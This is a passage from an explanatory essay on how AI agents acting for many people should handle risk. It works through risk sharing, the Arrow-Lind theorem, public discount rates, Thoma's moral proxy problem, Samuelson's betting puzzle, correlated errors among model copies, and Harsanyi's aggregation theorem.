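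In the standard case of constant absolute risk aversion, a person's risk tolerance stays the same however rich they become. Suppose Ines has a tolerance of $1,000 and Omar has one of $4,000, and they are offered a coin flip that wins $2,000 or loses $1,400, a gain of $300 on average. The table shows what the gamble is worth to each of them, in certainty equivalents, under different splits.

| Split | Worth to Ines | Worth to Omar | Total |
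|---|---|---|---|
| Ines takes it all | −$740 | $0 | −$740 |
| Omar takes it all | $0 | −$51 | −$51 |
| 50% each | −$175 | +$60 | −$114 |
| Ines 20%, Omar 80% | +$3 | +$13 | +$16 |

Each would turn the gamble down alone, and Ines would turn down half of it, but both gain from a 20–80 split. To see where those shares come from, let s be Ines's share. Her part of the gamble has variance s²σ² and Omar's has variance (1 − s)²σ², so the risk costs the two of them about

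½σ² × [s²/τ₁ + (1 − s)²/τ₂]

This cost is lowest when s/τ₁ = (1 − s)/τ₂, so s = τ₁/(τ₁ + τ₂), or 20%. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) gives the same rule in terms of risk aversion, where one person's share is the other's risk aversion divided by the sum of both. At the best split, the cost falls to σ²/(2(τ₁ + τ₂)), so Ines and Omar together should choose like one person with a tolerance of $5,000.

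The economist Robert Wilson developed the general theory in 1968 for groups he called syndicates, whose members agree in advance on who gets what in each outcome. Simply adding the members' risk tolerances works only if the members have constant absolute risk aversion and agree about the odds. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result for members with different beliefs. Hara and Kuzmics (2002) studied groups whose members' risk tolerances grow with wealth at different rates. As such a group gets wealthier, its aversion to proportional risks moves from that of its most cautious member toward that of its boldest.

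### When the shares are already fixed

An agent usually can't choose how its principals divide the results. Smith shows that a shareholder with risk tolerance τ who owns a share s of a company wants it to act with a risk tolerance of τ/s. With a 20–80 split, Ines wants a tolerance of $1,000/0.2 = $5,000 and Omar wants $4,000/0.8 = $5,000, so they agree about every gamble. If they own half each, Ines wants $2,000 and Omar wants $8,000. A company that never goes against its shareholders' unanimous preference must use a tolerance between these figures, but that requirement doesn't determine which one.

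If a million people with risk tolerances of $25,000 own equal shares of a company, each wants it to act with a tolerance of $25 billion. An agent that applied one owner's tolerance to the total would be a million times too cautious.

Real companies may make a milder version of this mistake. The decision analyst Ronald Howard found that top executives typically set their company's risk tolerance at about a sixth of the book value of its equity. Smith combined his own formulas with published estimates of individuals' risk tolerances and concluded that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should tolerate much more risk than that.

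### The theorem and its derivation

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied similar reasoning to governments. Suppose that n taxpayers share a public project equally and that its net benefit has variance σ². Each person's share has variance σ²/n², so a person with absolute risk aversion A needs compensation of about ½Aσ²/n² for the risk. Adding this up over n people gives

n × ½Aσ²/n² = ½Aσ²/n

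The total risk premium across all taxpayers shrinks toward zero as the number of taxpayers grows. With enough taxpayers, a government can therefore judge the project by its average net benefit alone, even though every taxpayer is risk-averse.

Take a project with a standard deviation of $100 million, and people with A = 0.00004, which is a risk tolerance of $25,000.

| People sharing the project | Standard deviation of each share | Compensation per person | Total compensation |
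|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $2 million |
| 10 million | $10 | 0.2 cents | $20,000 |

If people differ, A in the formula is their average risk aversion, and large errors in measuring it hardly matter. If the true average were ten times higher, the total for 10 million people would rise to only $200,000. An agent in this position could skip the questionnaires and lotteries.

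Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result depends on spreading each investment's risk over many people, not on pooling many investments. It therefore holds for a single project, without needing gains and losses to average out over repeated gambles.

### People who dislike even tiny gambles

The derivation assumes that halving a gamble cuts the compensation for its risk to a quarter. This is true of expected utility with a smooth utility curve, but not of Buchak's formula. Suppose that 10 million people share a coin flip between $100 million and nothing, and that each has the risk function r(p) = p² and utility linear in money. Each person's share is a coin flip between $10 and nothing, which they value at 0.25 × 10 = $2.50. Together they value the gamble at $25 million, half its average payoff. Ten such people would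 also value it at $25 million, so spreading the risk among more people doesn't reduce the total compensation for it.

Many people seem to be averse to small gambles. The students in l'Haridon and Vieider's experiments, for example, gave a 90% chance of a modest prize clearly less than 90% weight. This aversion would shrink if people considered their $10 gamble together with the much larger uncertainties in their lives. Since people tend to judge small gambles in isolation, an agent has to decide whether to defer to a caution that they might drop if they considered their other risks too.

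### When a project moves with people's incomes

Arrow and Lind also assumed that a project's returns are unrelated to people's other income. Call the project's return X and a person's other income Y. The variance of the person's total income is then

Var(Y + X/n) = Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y)/n + σ²/n²

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the project tends to do well when the person is already doing well. Multiplying the two terms that involve the project by ½A, and adding up over n people, gives the total cost of its risk:

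A × Cov(X, Y) + ½Aσ²/n

The number of people cancels out of the first term, so spreading the risk among more people doesn't reduce it. Suppose each of the 10 million people has an income with a standard deviation of $5,000 and a correlation of only 0.1 with the project's return. The covariance term is then 0.00004 × 0.1 × $100 million × $5,000, or $2 million. That is 100 times the $20,000 that remained when the project's return was independent of people's incomes. With a correlation of −0.1, the project would be worth about $2 million more than its average return, because it would tend to pay more when people's incomes were low.

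In *Stress discounting*, Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025) compare a railway, which is most useful when the economy is growing, with mass-vaccination facilities, which are most useful in a pandemic that may also cause a recession. If the two have the same average net benefit, a risk-averse society should prefer the vaccination facilities.

Arrow and Lind explicitly assumed that a project's returns are "independent of other components of national income" (quoted in Gollier, 2025, *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*). According to a textbook chapter, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, they ensured this independence by supposing that the government pays all the costs, collects all the benefits and distributes the net result in untaxed lump sums. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A note on the Arrow-Lind theorem*, object that many real projects don't work this way. An irrigation scheme, for instance,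 raises farmers' incomes, which the government then taxes.

Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, accept the theorem but argue that officials and economists wrongly extended it to public projects in general, and that this error helped the public sector expand in several Western countries. The theorem justifies ignoring risk only for projects that are independent of the wider economy and whose benefits reach a large population.

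Gollier estimates that using one discount rate for all projects, whatever their risk, reduces welfare as much as a permanent 15–45% cut in consumption would. In his model, private investors also ignore differences in risk, so the loss is likely to be smaller if only governments do.

### Harms that people can't divide, or that fall on a few

Some risks don't get smaller for each person when more people bear them. If a factory may pollute a city's air, one resident's exposure doesn't reduce another's. The economist Anthony Fisher raised this objection to the theorem in 1973. If σ² now stands for the variance of one person's loss, each person needs ½Aσ², and the total, ½Aσ²n, grows with the population.

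A safety failure in widely used software has the same structure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in an AI agent exposes its users' bank details and costs every user $10,000. The average loss is $100 per user, and people with A = 0.00004 need about $20 more each as compensation for the risk. This extra compensation totals about $200 million for 10 million users and $400 million for 20 million. The developer can't treat the risk as negligible just because many people share it, since each user still faces the full $10,000 loss.

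Other projects benefit many people but put only a few at risk. Suppose 10 million taxpayers pay for a dam and 1,000 families live below it, each facing an uncertain loss with a standard deviation of $10,000. With the same risk aversion, each family would need $2,000 to compensate for the risk, or $2 million in all. If the taxpayers fully insured the families and the losses were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation per taxpayer would be $1 and the total cost of the risk would be about $200. Arrow and Lind's result applies only when the taxpayers provide this insurance. Whether the families ought to bear the risk without it is partly a question of fairness, which the formula doesn't address.

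### What governments now do about risk

Governments compare present costs with future benefits using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future benefits. Adding a risk premium to the rate makes risky projects look less attractive. On the broad reading of Arrow and Lind, public projects need no risk premium.

In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) find that reading hard to support on the latest evidence. They summarise the theorem as a claim about how well diversified the government is, which is closer to the pooling argument that Arrow and Lind set aside. But Freeman and Groom's objection applies to both arguments, because the average public project tends to do better when the economy does, and neither pooling nor spreading removes that risk.

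Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects lasting up to 30 years, the sum of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% premium for risk that moves with the economy. For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend a premium of −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. At these rates, an expected benefit of £100 million in 20 years is worth about £55 million today from an ordinary project and £74 million from one that protects against disasters. With no adjustment for risk, both would be worth £67 million.

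The UK government has since cut its main rate from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's official guidance on appraising public spending, incorporated a new approach to discounting in October. The old rate already included 1% for catastrophic risk, so the review's proposal would keep the size of that adjustment but change the reason for it.

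France goes further and sets a separate rate for each project. Evaluators start from a risk-free rate of 1.2% and add 2% multiplied by the project's beta, which measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with national consumption. Cherbonnier and colleagues report that few evaluators have tried to estimate beta. Most have assumed it equals 1, which gives nearly every project the same 3.2% rate. The Netherlands has a simpler system with three rates, from 1.6% to 2.9%.

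Norway also varied its discount rates by risk but recommended a single 4% after a 2012 report found that analysts were unsure how to classify projects. The report also warned that interested parties could choose the classification that gave the answer they wanted. In the United States, an executive order of January 2025 told the budget office to bring back its 2003 guidance on regulation. That guidance uses rates of 3% and 7% and, according to Cherbonnier and colleagues, doesn't address the risk of particular projects.

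### Which decisions by an AI agent fit the theorem

A lawsuit on behalf of a large cooperative comes close to the ideal case. Suppose an AI agent must decide whether to settle for $10 million or go to trial, with an even chance of winning $25 million or nothing. A million members will split the proceeds equally, so each is choosing between $10 and a coin flip for $25. At A = 0.00004, the risk costs each member about a third of a cent, while the trial is worth $2.50 more on average. The verdict is also unrelated to the members' wages or savings, so the agent should go to trial even if all the members are cautious with their own money. The agent would make the same choice whether it deferred to the members or was risk-neutral in total money, unless the members dislike even small gambles in the way Buchak's formula allows.

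Now suppose an agent invests the retirement savings of a million people. Shares tend to fall in recessions, when some of those people lose their jobs, so the covariance term remains. Each client also bears the whole risk to their own savings, and the agent still needs to know how much risk each one wants.

The number of users is also irrelevant when an agent makes a separate decision for each of them. A travel agent with a million users doesn't spread the loss from one traveller's missed connection across the rest, so its size gives it no reason to be risk-neutral with any one traveller's money. Similarly, a health service can share the cost of a failed treatment among taxpayers, but it can't spread the patient's lost years of life across the population.

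An operator can sometimes change who bears the loss. In the earlier example of three users booking a trip, the cautious user paid £400 for a direct flight to avoid a tight connection that would have cost £340 on average. If the operator charged £340 and paid for missed connections itself, this user would save £60 and face no financial risk. One missed connection would cost £900, or 9p each if 10,000 customers shared it. The operator would no longer need to know how cautious each traveller is about money. But travellers would have less reason to hurry between flights, so the operator might have to charge more than £340 or leave them to pay part of the £900.

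## Making the same risky choice many times: users' and designers' points of view

A developer who decides how cautious an AI travel agent should be makes that choice for every user's bookings at once. Each traveller bears only their own losses, but the developer can predict roughly what a million bookings will cost in total. A level of caution may therefore look wasteful over a million bookings even if it looks sensible for one.

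### The moral proxy problem

An artificial agent that isn't morally responsible for its own choices acts as a proxy for a person, but it is often unclear which person. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for its user, or for whoever would otherwise make the individual choice, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator. It could also stand in for the designers and regulators who control many such agents.

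The designer of an artificial agent writes its rule for risky choices in advance and has time to think about it. Hardly anyone was in this position before artificial agents. A rescue coordinator might face one dramatic choice in a career, and no government can dictate how drivers react in a split second.

Thoma compares the two points of view using cases in which every life counts equally. In one, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Going to Accident 2 would save more lives on average (1.5 versus 1), but Thoma expects many people to choose Accident 1 and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A coordinator with the risk function r(p) = p² would value Accident 2 at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives.

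Now suppose a designer has to set one rule for 100 independent cases like this. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the 100 rescues succeed. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

P(X ≤ 33) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 33)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

This is about 1 in 2,300, well below Thoma's bound of 0.5%. Even a designer with r(p) = p² would value the 100 gambles together at about 142 lives, so they would choose Accident 2 every time.

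In the other case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming from behind. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

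Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying in the lane causes 300 deaths on average, with a 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 (Thoma puts this chance below 0.1%). Always changing lanes causes 200 deaths on average, with a 0.7% chance of more than 250. If the two rules' outcomes are independent, the chance that changing lanes causes more deaths than staying is roughly 1 in 10,000.

Staying in lane makes sense only for someone who treats a 0.1% risk as more than half as serious as a 0.3% risk. The cautious function r(p) = p² still favours changing lanes, because it roughly doubles the weight of both risks. But many people may weigh the risks in a way that favours staying. With l'Haridon and Vieider's worldwide estimates, the two risks get weights of 1.41% and 2.71%, so the typical student would narrowly prefer to stay, although those estimates come from choices about modest sums of money.

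### How many repetitions it takes

Thoma suggests lowering the gamble's chance of success to 34% for readers who find it hard to accept caution when the chance is 50%. Accident 2 is then only slightly better on average, and choosing Accident 1 looks even more reasonable. But the smaller advantage also weakens the case for risk neutrality from the designer's point of view, as the table shows.

| Chance of saving three | Average saved in 100 cases | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Cases needed to bring the chance of doing worse to about 1% |
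|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 0.04% | 50 |
| 40% | 120 | 9% | 300 |
| 34% | 102 | 46% | 27,000 |

If the gamble has a 34% chance of success, a regional rescue authority that takes it in 100 cases has almost an even chance of saving fewer people than it would with the sure option. A company whose software takes the same gamble in tens of thousands of cases can be nearly certain of saving more. Both set a rule for many cases, but a moderately cautious authority could reasonably prefer the sure rescues.

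### Arguments for each point of view

Much of the debate about self-driving cars takes the user's point of view for granted. Writers ask what a car should do in a single crash and assume that designers should build the answer into every car. Some argue that fixed ethics settings are paternalistic and that owners should choose their own. Thoma replies that this argument assumes the choice belongs to owners, since imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make.

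Thoma finds an appeal to liberal neutrality more promising. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, so companies and governments should avoid imposing one answer where individuals can each have their own. Neutrality can also support a common setting. If every driver would choose a selfish setting for their own car but would prefer that all cars had altruistic ones, everyone has a reason to accept a rule requiring altruistic settings. But in Thoma's two cases, one agent's choice doesn't affect the results of another's, so a cautious user has no such reason to accept risk neutrality.

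Users are also closer to the harm. They decide whether to use the car, may be in it when it crashes, and have to live with the memory. If they are held responsible for what the car does, it seems unfair to judge them for a choice that makes sense only when it is made across thousands of cars.

Thoma observes, in favour of the designer's point of view, that designers' decisions determine thousands of outcomes. A designer would have to ignore foreseeable deaths to build a cautious agent. Another argument draws on work by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Whether a particular car ever has to cause harm is partly luck, so it seems unfair to blame its owner and not the owners of identical cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all the users responsible as a group, but Thoma points out that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness. The drawback of adopting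 the designer's view is that companies or governments take over decisions that individuals used to make, and sometimes make choices that thoughtful individuals would reject.

Many writers think that designers and users share responsibility for what artificial agents do. Thoma argues that shared responsibility is harder to maintain if the two points of view justify different designs. If cautious cars cause more deaths overall, their designers can object that they built what users wanted. If a risk-neutral rescue system saves nobody when it could have saved one person, its user can object that they would never have taken that gamble. Thoma adds that the two sides can't simply negotiate, because they would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one rescue or thousands.

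That last point seems too strong. A designer and a user can consider both descriptions of the problem and still agree on a range of settings. The designer would then be responsible for the range, and the user for the setting chosen within it.

### Samuelson's puzzle

Economists already knew of a similar reversal within a single person. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin flip that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Together, the bets would win him $5,000 on average, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which again has a probability of about 0.04%.

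Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. He proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way, they must also refuse the series. After 99 bets, the hundredth is a single bet, which they would refuse whatever had happened so far. A series of 100 is therefore worse for them than a series of 99, which is worse than 98, and so on down to no bets. Samuelson advised asking for 100 bets at a hundredth of the size, which would divide the risk instead of adding to it.

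The proof depends heavily on the condition that the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. If a person refuses the bet, the $200 gain must add less utility than the $100 loss removes, so each dollar gained is worth less than half as much to them as each dollar lost. If they would refuse at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by more than half with each $300 they gain. Once they were $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% as much to them, which is hard to believe of anyone. Samuelson himself notes that a long series may be worth accepting for someone who would take the single bet if they were richer. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) shows that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

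Thoma (2019, *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*) thinks the colleague's preferences are sensible even if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Buchak's formula can explain them. If his utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$25 to him, two are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9. A hundred are worth about $4,155 by the exact binomial calculation, slightly more than the $4,005 Thoma reports. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n, so his risk aversion reduces the bets' value by a smaller and smaller share.

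This creates a difficulty for Buchak's theory, because life is a long series of risky choices. Suppose the colleague gets the same offer on each of 100 days. If he is a resolute chooser, who picks the plan he likes best at the start and keeps to it, he will accept every bet. If he is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts his own later choices and works backwards, he will expect to refuse the last bet, and therefore the one before it, and will end up refusing them all. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that resolute people who follow Buchak's formula and consider all the choices ahead of them will behave almost as expected utility theory recommends, so the caution the formula was meant to justify largely disappears. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion.

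The difficulty matters in practice for agents that repeatedly make the same kind of choice for one user. The cautious traveller in the earlier example preferred a £400 direct flight to a tight connection that was £60 cheaper on average. If this traveller considers several independent trips together, using the same r(p) = p², the direct flight remains better for up to four trips. For five, the tight connections are as bad as a guaranteed cost of £1,993, compared with £2,000 for direct flights. An agent that books this user's travel every month could therefore accept the tight connections and still defer fully to the user's attitude to the total cost. Thoma accepts that risk neutrality can be right for users who face a risk often, but the rescue and lane-changing choices are too rare for this to apply.

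Zhao extends the argument to rare choices by treating them as part of the series that everyone faces. On this view, a coordinator should follow the rule they would want all coordinators to follow. The coordinator could object that their choice doesn't influence what the others do. Zhao answers that the coordinator would be exempting themselves, without any reason, from a rule they endorse for everyone else. A designer doesn't need this disputed step, because their single decision settles all the cases.

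### When copies make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent. If one shared fact decides every rescue at Accident 2, the 100 gambles become a single gamble between saving 300 people and saving nobody. A designer with r(p) = p² values that gamble at 75 lives and would prefer to save 100 for certain. Zhao makes the same point about Samuelson's bets. If one coin toss settles all 100 bets, the bettor either gains $20,000 or loses $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that gamble.

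Even a weak correlation matters. If each case has variance σ² and any two cases have correlation ρ, the total over n cases has variance

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the original rescue gamble, σ is 1.5 lives. The total over 100 cases has a standard deviation of 15 lives when ρ = 0 and almost 50 when ρ = 0.1. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, this raises the chance of saving fewer than 100 people from 0.04% to about 16%. Even with a million cases, the chance of doing worse than the safe rule stays near 15%, because the standard deviation of the average result per case never falls below σ√ρ, or 0.47 lives.

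Copies of a language model have the same training and much the same weaknesses. Bakshi and colleagues found that a model gives nearly the same investment advice each time it gets an identical prompt. If that advice is wrong for one client, it will be wrong for every client with the same details. Copies can also get the same question wrong in different ways, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

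Shared errors about probabilities are especially dangerous. Suppose the rescue software estimates a 50% chance of success at Accident 2 when the true figure is 30%. Choosing Accident 2 then saves only 90 people per 100 cases on average. Over 100 cases, there is a 78% chance that it saves fewer people than the safe rule, and over 10,000 cases this is almost certain. Or suppose a fleet of cars underestimates how fast traffic is approaching from behind, and so puts the risk of a crash at 0.1% when it is really 0.2%. Always changing lanes then causes 400 deaths per 100,000 cases instead of 200. Human drivers misjudge speeds too, but their errors vary more from one driver to the next.

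Designers can reduce this danger if they can stop after a bad start. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* considers a social experiment, such as legalising recreational drugs, that has an even chance of reducing each generation's welfare by 100 units or increasing it by 200. A planner with r(p) = p² who looks at one generation values the experiment at −25 and refuses. If the planner looks at two generations and can end a harmful experiment after the first, the possible results are −100 and +400, which the planner values at −100 + 0.25 × 500 = +25. Developers can likewise release an agent to a few users first, as long as its mistakes show up quickly and the developers can correct them.

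### When the gains go to different people

Samuelson's colleague would collect all the winnings from his 100 bets and pay all the losses, but a designer's total usually combines gains and losses that fall on different people.

Suppose 10,000 patients each face the choice between the two treatments described earlier, and all of them would rather lose 2 years of life for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 18. If they all get the treatment they prefer, they lose 20,000 life-years in total. If they all get the risky treatment, they lose 18,000 on average, and if their results are independent, the chance that they lose more than 20,000 is only about 1 in 8,000. A health service that wanted to save as many life-years as possible would override the patients' preference and save about 2,000.

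But repetition doesn't make the treatment any safer for an individual patient. Each still has a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and about 1,000 of them will. Patients with r(p) = p² find that prospect as bad as a certain loss of 3.42 years. By their own valuations, overriding them makes the group worse off by the equivalent of 14,200 life-years. They would all object beforehand, so the policy violates ex ante Pareto.

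Stefánsson defends the planner's side of a similar case. A physician can treat 100 patients, and treatment gives each an independent, even chance of losing 1 unit of welfare or gaining 2. He thinks even a moderately risk-averse physician should treat them, because the chance that total welfare falls is only 0.04%. With the risk function r(p) = p², the physician values the total at about +41.5. But if the patients have the same risk function, each values their own treatment at −0.25, and these values sum to −25. The argument therefore works only if the physician should apply caution to the total rather than to each patient's prospects.

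Public health bodies already face this problem. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, explains that they usually compare treatments by expected quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The quality weights come from surveys of how people value different states of health, but the standard method ignores their attitudes to risk. Thoma calls the result "pure risk paternalism". Thoma describes a study that compared surgery for an enlarged prostate with watchful waiting, for an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man. Surgery was better in expected quality-adjusted years, but waiting was better once the model included mild to moderate risk aversion. A policy of funding only surgery would therefore impose on many cautious patients the option that is worse by their own standards.

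The victims in the rescue case have no comparable complaint. Each of them either lives or dies, so they want the highest chance of living whatever their attitude to risk. For someone equally likely to be any of the four victims, always choosing Accident 1 gives a 25% chance of rescue, and always choosing Accident 2 gives 37.5%. The caution is the coordinator's, so a designer can override it without overriding the victims' attitudes to risk.

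## Adding up individual utilities: Harsanyi's theorem

Anyone who chooses for many people needs a way to combine what each option is worth to each of them. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under conditions many economists accept, there is only one way to do it, which is to multiply everyone's utility by a weight and add up the results. The conditions are:

1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, and everyone agrees on the probabilities.
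2. Society's ranking, meaning the one that someone acting for the whole group should use, also follows expected utility with those probabilities.
3. Society's ranking satisfies a strong form of ex ante Pareto. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, society ranks it higher.

Positive weights a₁ to aₙ then exist such that a prospect's value to society is

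W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where Uᵢ is the prospect's expected utility for person i and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The theorem doesn't cover people who follow Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², because they don't maximise expected utility.

### Why the utilities add up

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. In a version with money, Mia and Leo can each receive anything from £0 to £225. Mia's utility for £x is √x, so she is risk-averse in money, and Leo's is x, so he is risk-neutral.

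Consider two coin flips. In the first, both people get £100 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, only Mia gets £100 on heads and only Leo gets £100 on tails. Each person has an even chance of £100 in both cases, so neither minds which flip takes place, and by ex ante Pareto society must be indifferent too. Let W(m, l) be the social value of giving Mia £m and Leo £l, with W(0, 0) = 0. Because society's ranking follows expected utility,

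½W(100, 100) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(100, 0) + ½W(0, 100)

and so W(100, 100) = W(100, 0) + W(0, 100). The same reasoning works for any other payments, so social value always splits into a part for Mia and a part for Leo.

Mia's part must also match her own utility. She gets a utility of 10 from £100 and 15 from £225, so £100 is exactly as good for her as a two-thirds chance of £225. If Leo gets nothing either way, society must agree with her, which means that W(100, 0) = ⅔W(225, 0). Leo finds £100 as good as a 4/9 chance of £225. Therefore

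W(100, 100) = ⅔W(225, 0) + 4/9 W(0, 225)

The two fractions are Mia's and Leo's utilities for £100 on scales from 0 to 1. The weights, W(225, 0) and W(0, 225), are the social values of raising each person from nothing to £225 while the other has nothing. The proof doesn't determine how these two values compare.

The proof assumes that any payment to Mia can be paired with any payment to Leo, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. Someone who cares about equality might also reject the first step, because only the first flip leaves Mia and Leo equal.

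### How the weights set society's risk attitude

Suppose an agent must choose for both Mia and Leo between £100 each for certain and a single coin flip that gives them £225 each or nothing. Mia prefers the sure payment and Leo prefers the flip.

| | £100 each | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's utility (√x) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Leo's utility (x) | 100 | 112.5 |
| **Sum** | **110** | **120** |
| Mia's utility, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
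| Leo's utility, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **Sum** | **1.11** | **1.00** |

The agent gambles if it adds the original utilities and plays safe if it adds the rescaled ones. Both sets describe the two people equally well, because multiplying someone's utility by a positive constant doesn't change their choices. Even counting the money in thousands of pounds reverses the first result, with sums of 0.42 for the sure payment and 0.35 for the flip.

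The sure payment is better for society whenever Mia's weight is more than five times Leo's, and putting both utilities on a 0-to-1 scale makes it 15 times. With equal weights on the original utilities, the flip is as good for society as a sure £109.53 each. With weights of 15 to 1, the flip is as good as a sure £85.94 each. Other weights would give any figure between £56.25, Mia's own certainty equivalent, and £112.50, Leo's. In a choice like this, the theorem implies only that society's risk attitude lies between theirs.

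Harsanyi's second argument seems to supply equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences. If this observer maximises expected utility, they will rank options by the average of everyone's utilities. But Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the units of utility. Halving Mia's utility numbers and doubling her weight leaves the formula unchanged.

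### The Sen–Weymark objection

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a weighted sum of utilities may not equal total welfare, whatever the weights. Mia could be like Buchak's Alice, for whom extra money does less and less good, or like Bob, who dislikes risk to welfare itself. Her choices between gambles fit both explanations, but √x could measure her welfare only if she is like Alice.

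Suppose Mia is like Bob, and a pound adds one unit of welfare for either Mia or Leo. The agent has to divide £225 between them. Every split produces the same total welfare, but the sum of the rescaled utilities is highest when Mia gets £56.25 and Leo gets £168.75. Mia's dislike of risk therefore affects her share even though the division involves no risk. Dietrich considers risk attitudes irrelevant to how well off a society is without uncertainty.

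A more formal version of the objection starts from the fact that expected utility, U, is only one way to represent a person's preferences. Its cube would rank prospects in the same order, and so would any other increasing function of it. Likewise, multiplying everyone's e^U would give the same social ranking as adding everyone's U. The fact that a sum can represent society's ranking therefore doesn't show that the ranking adds up amounts of anything.

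If everyone is averse to risk in welfare, adding utilities also favours equality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility of √w for w units of welfare. Ten units shared between two people give a total utility of 4.47 if each person has 5, but 3.16 if one person has all 10. Giving more weight to benefits for the worse off is called prioritarianism, and Dietrich finds it ironic that Harsanyi's theorem supports it, since Harsanyi was a dedicated utilitarian.

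### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Harsanyi himself accepted Bernoulli's hypothesis, on which utility already measures welfare once it has suitable units.

The philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves have defended the view that there may be no fact about how much better one life is than another until we choose a way to measure it. Greaves compares this to boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, surface area or volume. If welfare is similar, we could use people's choices under risk to define its units, and the sum of utilities would then be total welfare by definition. Other methods make their own assumptions. For example, asking how many years in poor health are as good as one healthy year assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its years.

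Mongin and Pivato accept that the theorem doesn't prove that utility measures welfare, but they object to some critics' conclusion that utility can't measure welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016), Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without much examination, while those who relied on utilitarianism made little effort to answer it.

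Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another defence, based on impartiality. If swapping two people's welfare levels never makes an outcome better or worse, the theorem implies that everyone has the same utility function for welfare, and so the same attitude to risk in welfare. Neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this uniformity incredible. Most measured differences in people's risk attitudes concern money rather than welfare, so they don't directly refute uniformity, but they give little reason to believe it. It seems more plausible that people differ and that one of the argument's premises is false.

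### Putting utilities on a common scale

To use the theorem, an agent needs utilities in comparable units. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that each of the most widely studied methods for combining expected-utility preferences amounts to adding utilities measured in a common unit. The methods differ in which unit they use.

The 0-to-1 scale is one such method. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by how much it raises their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. To Mia, the sure £100 is worth a ⅔ chance of £225, and the flip gives her a ½ chance, so her preference for the sure £100 has a strength of ⅔ − ½ = 1/6. To Leo, the sure £100 is worth only a 4/9 chance of £225, so his preference for the flip has a strength of ½ − 4/9 = 1/18. Mia's preference counts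 three times as much as Leo's, so the agent chooses the sure £100.

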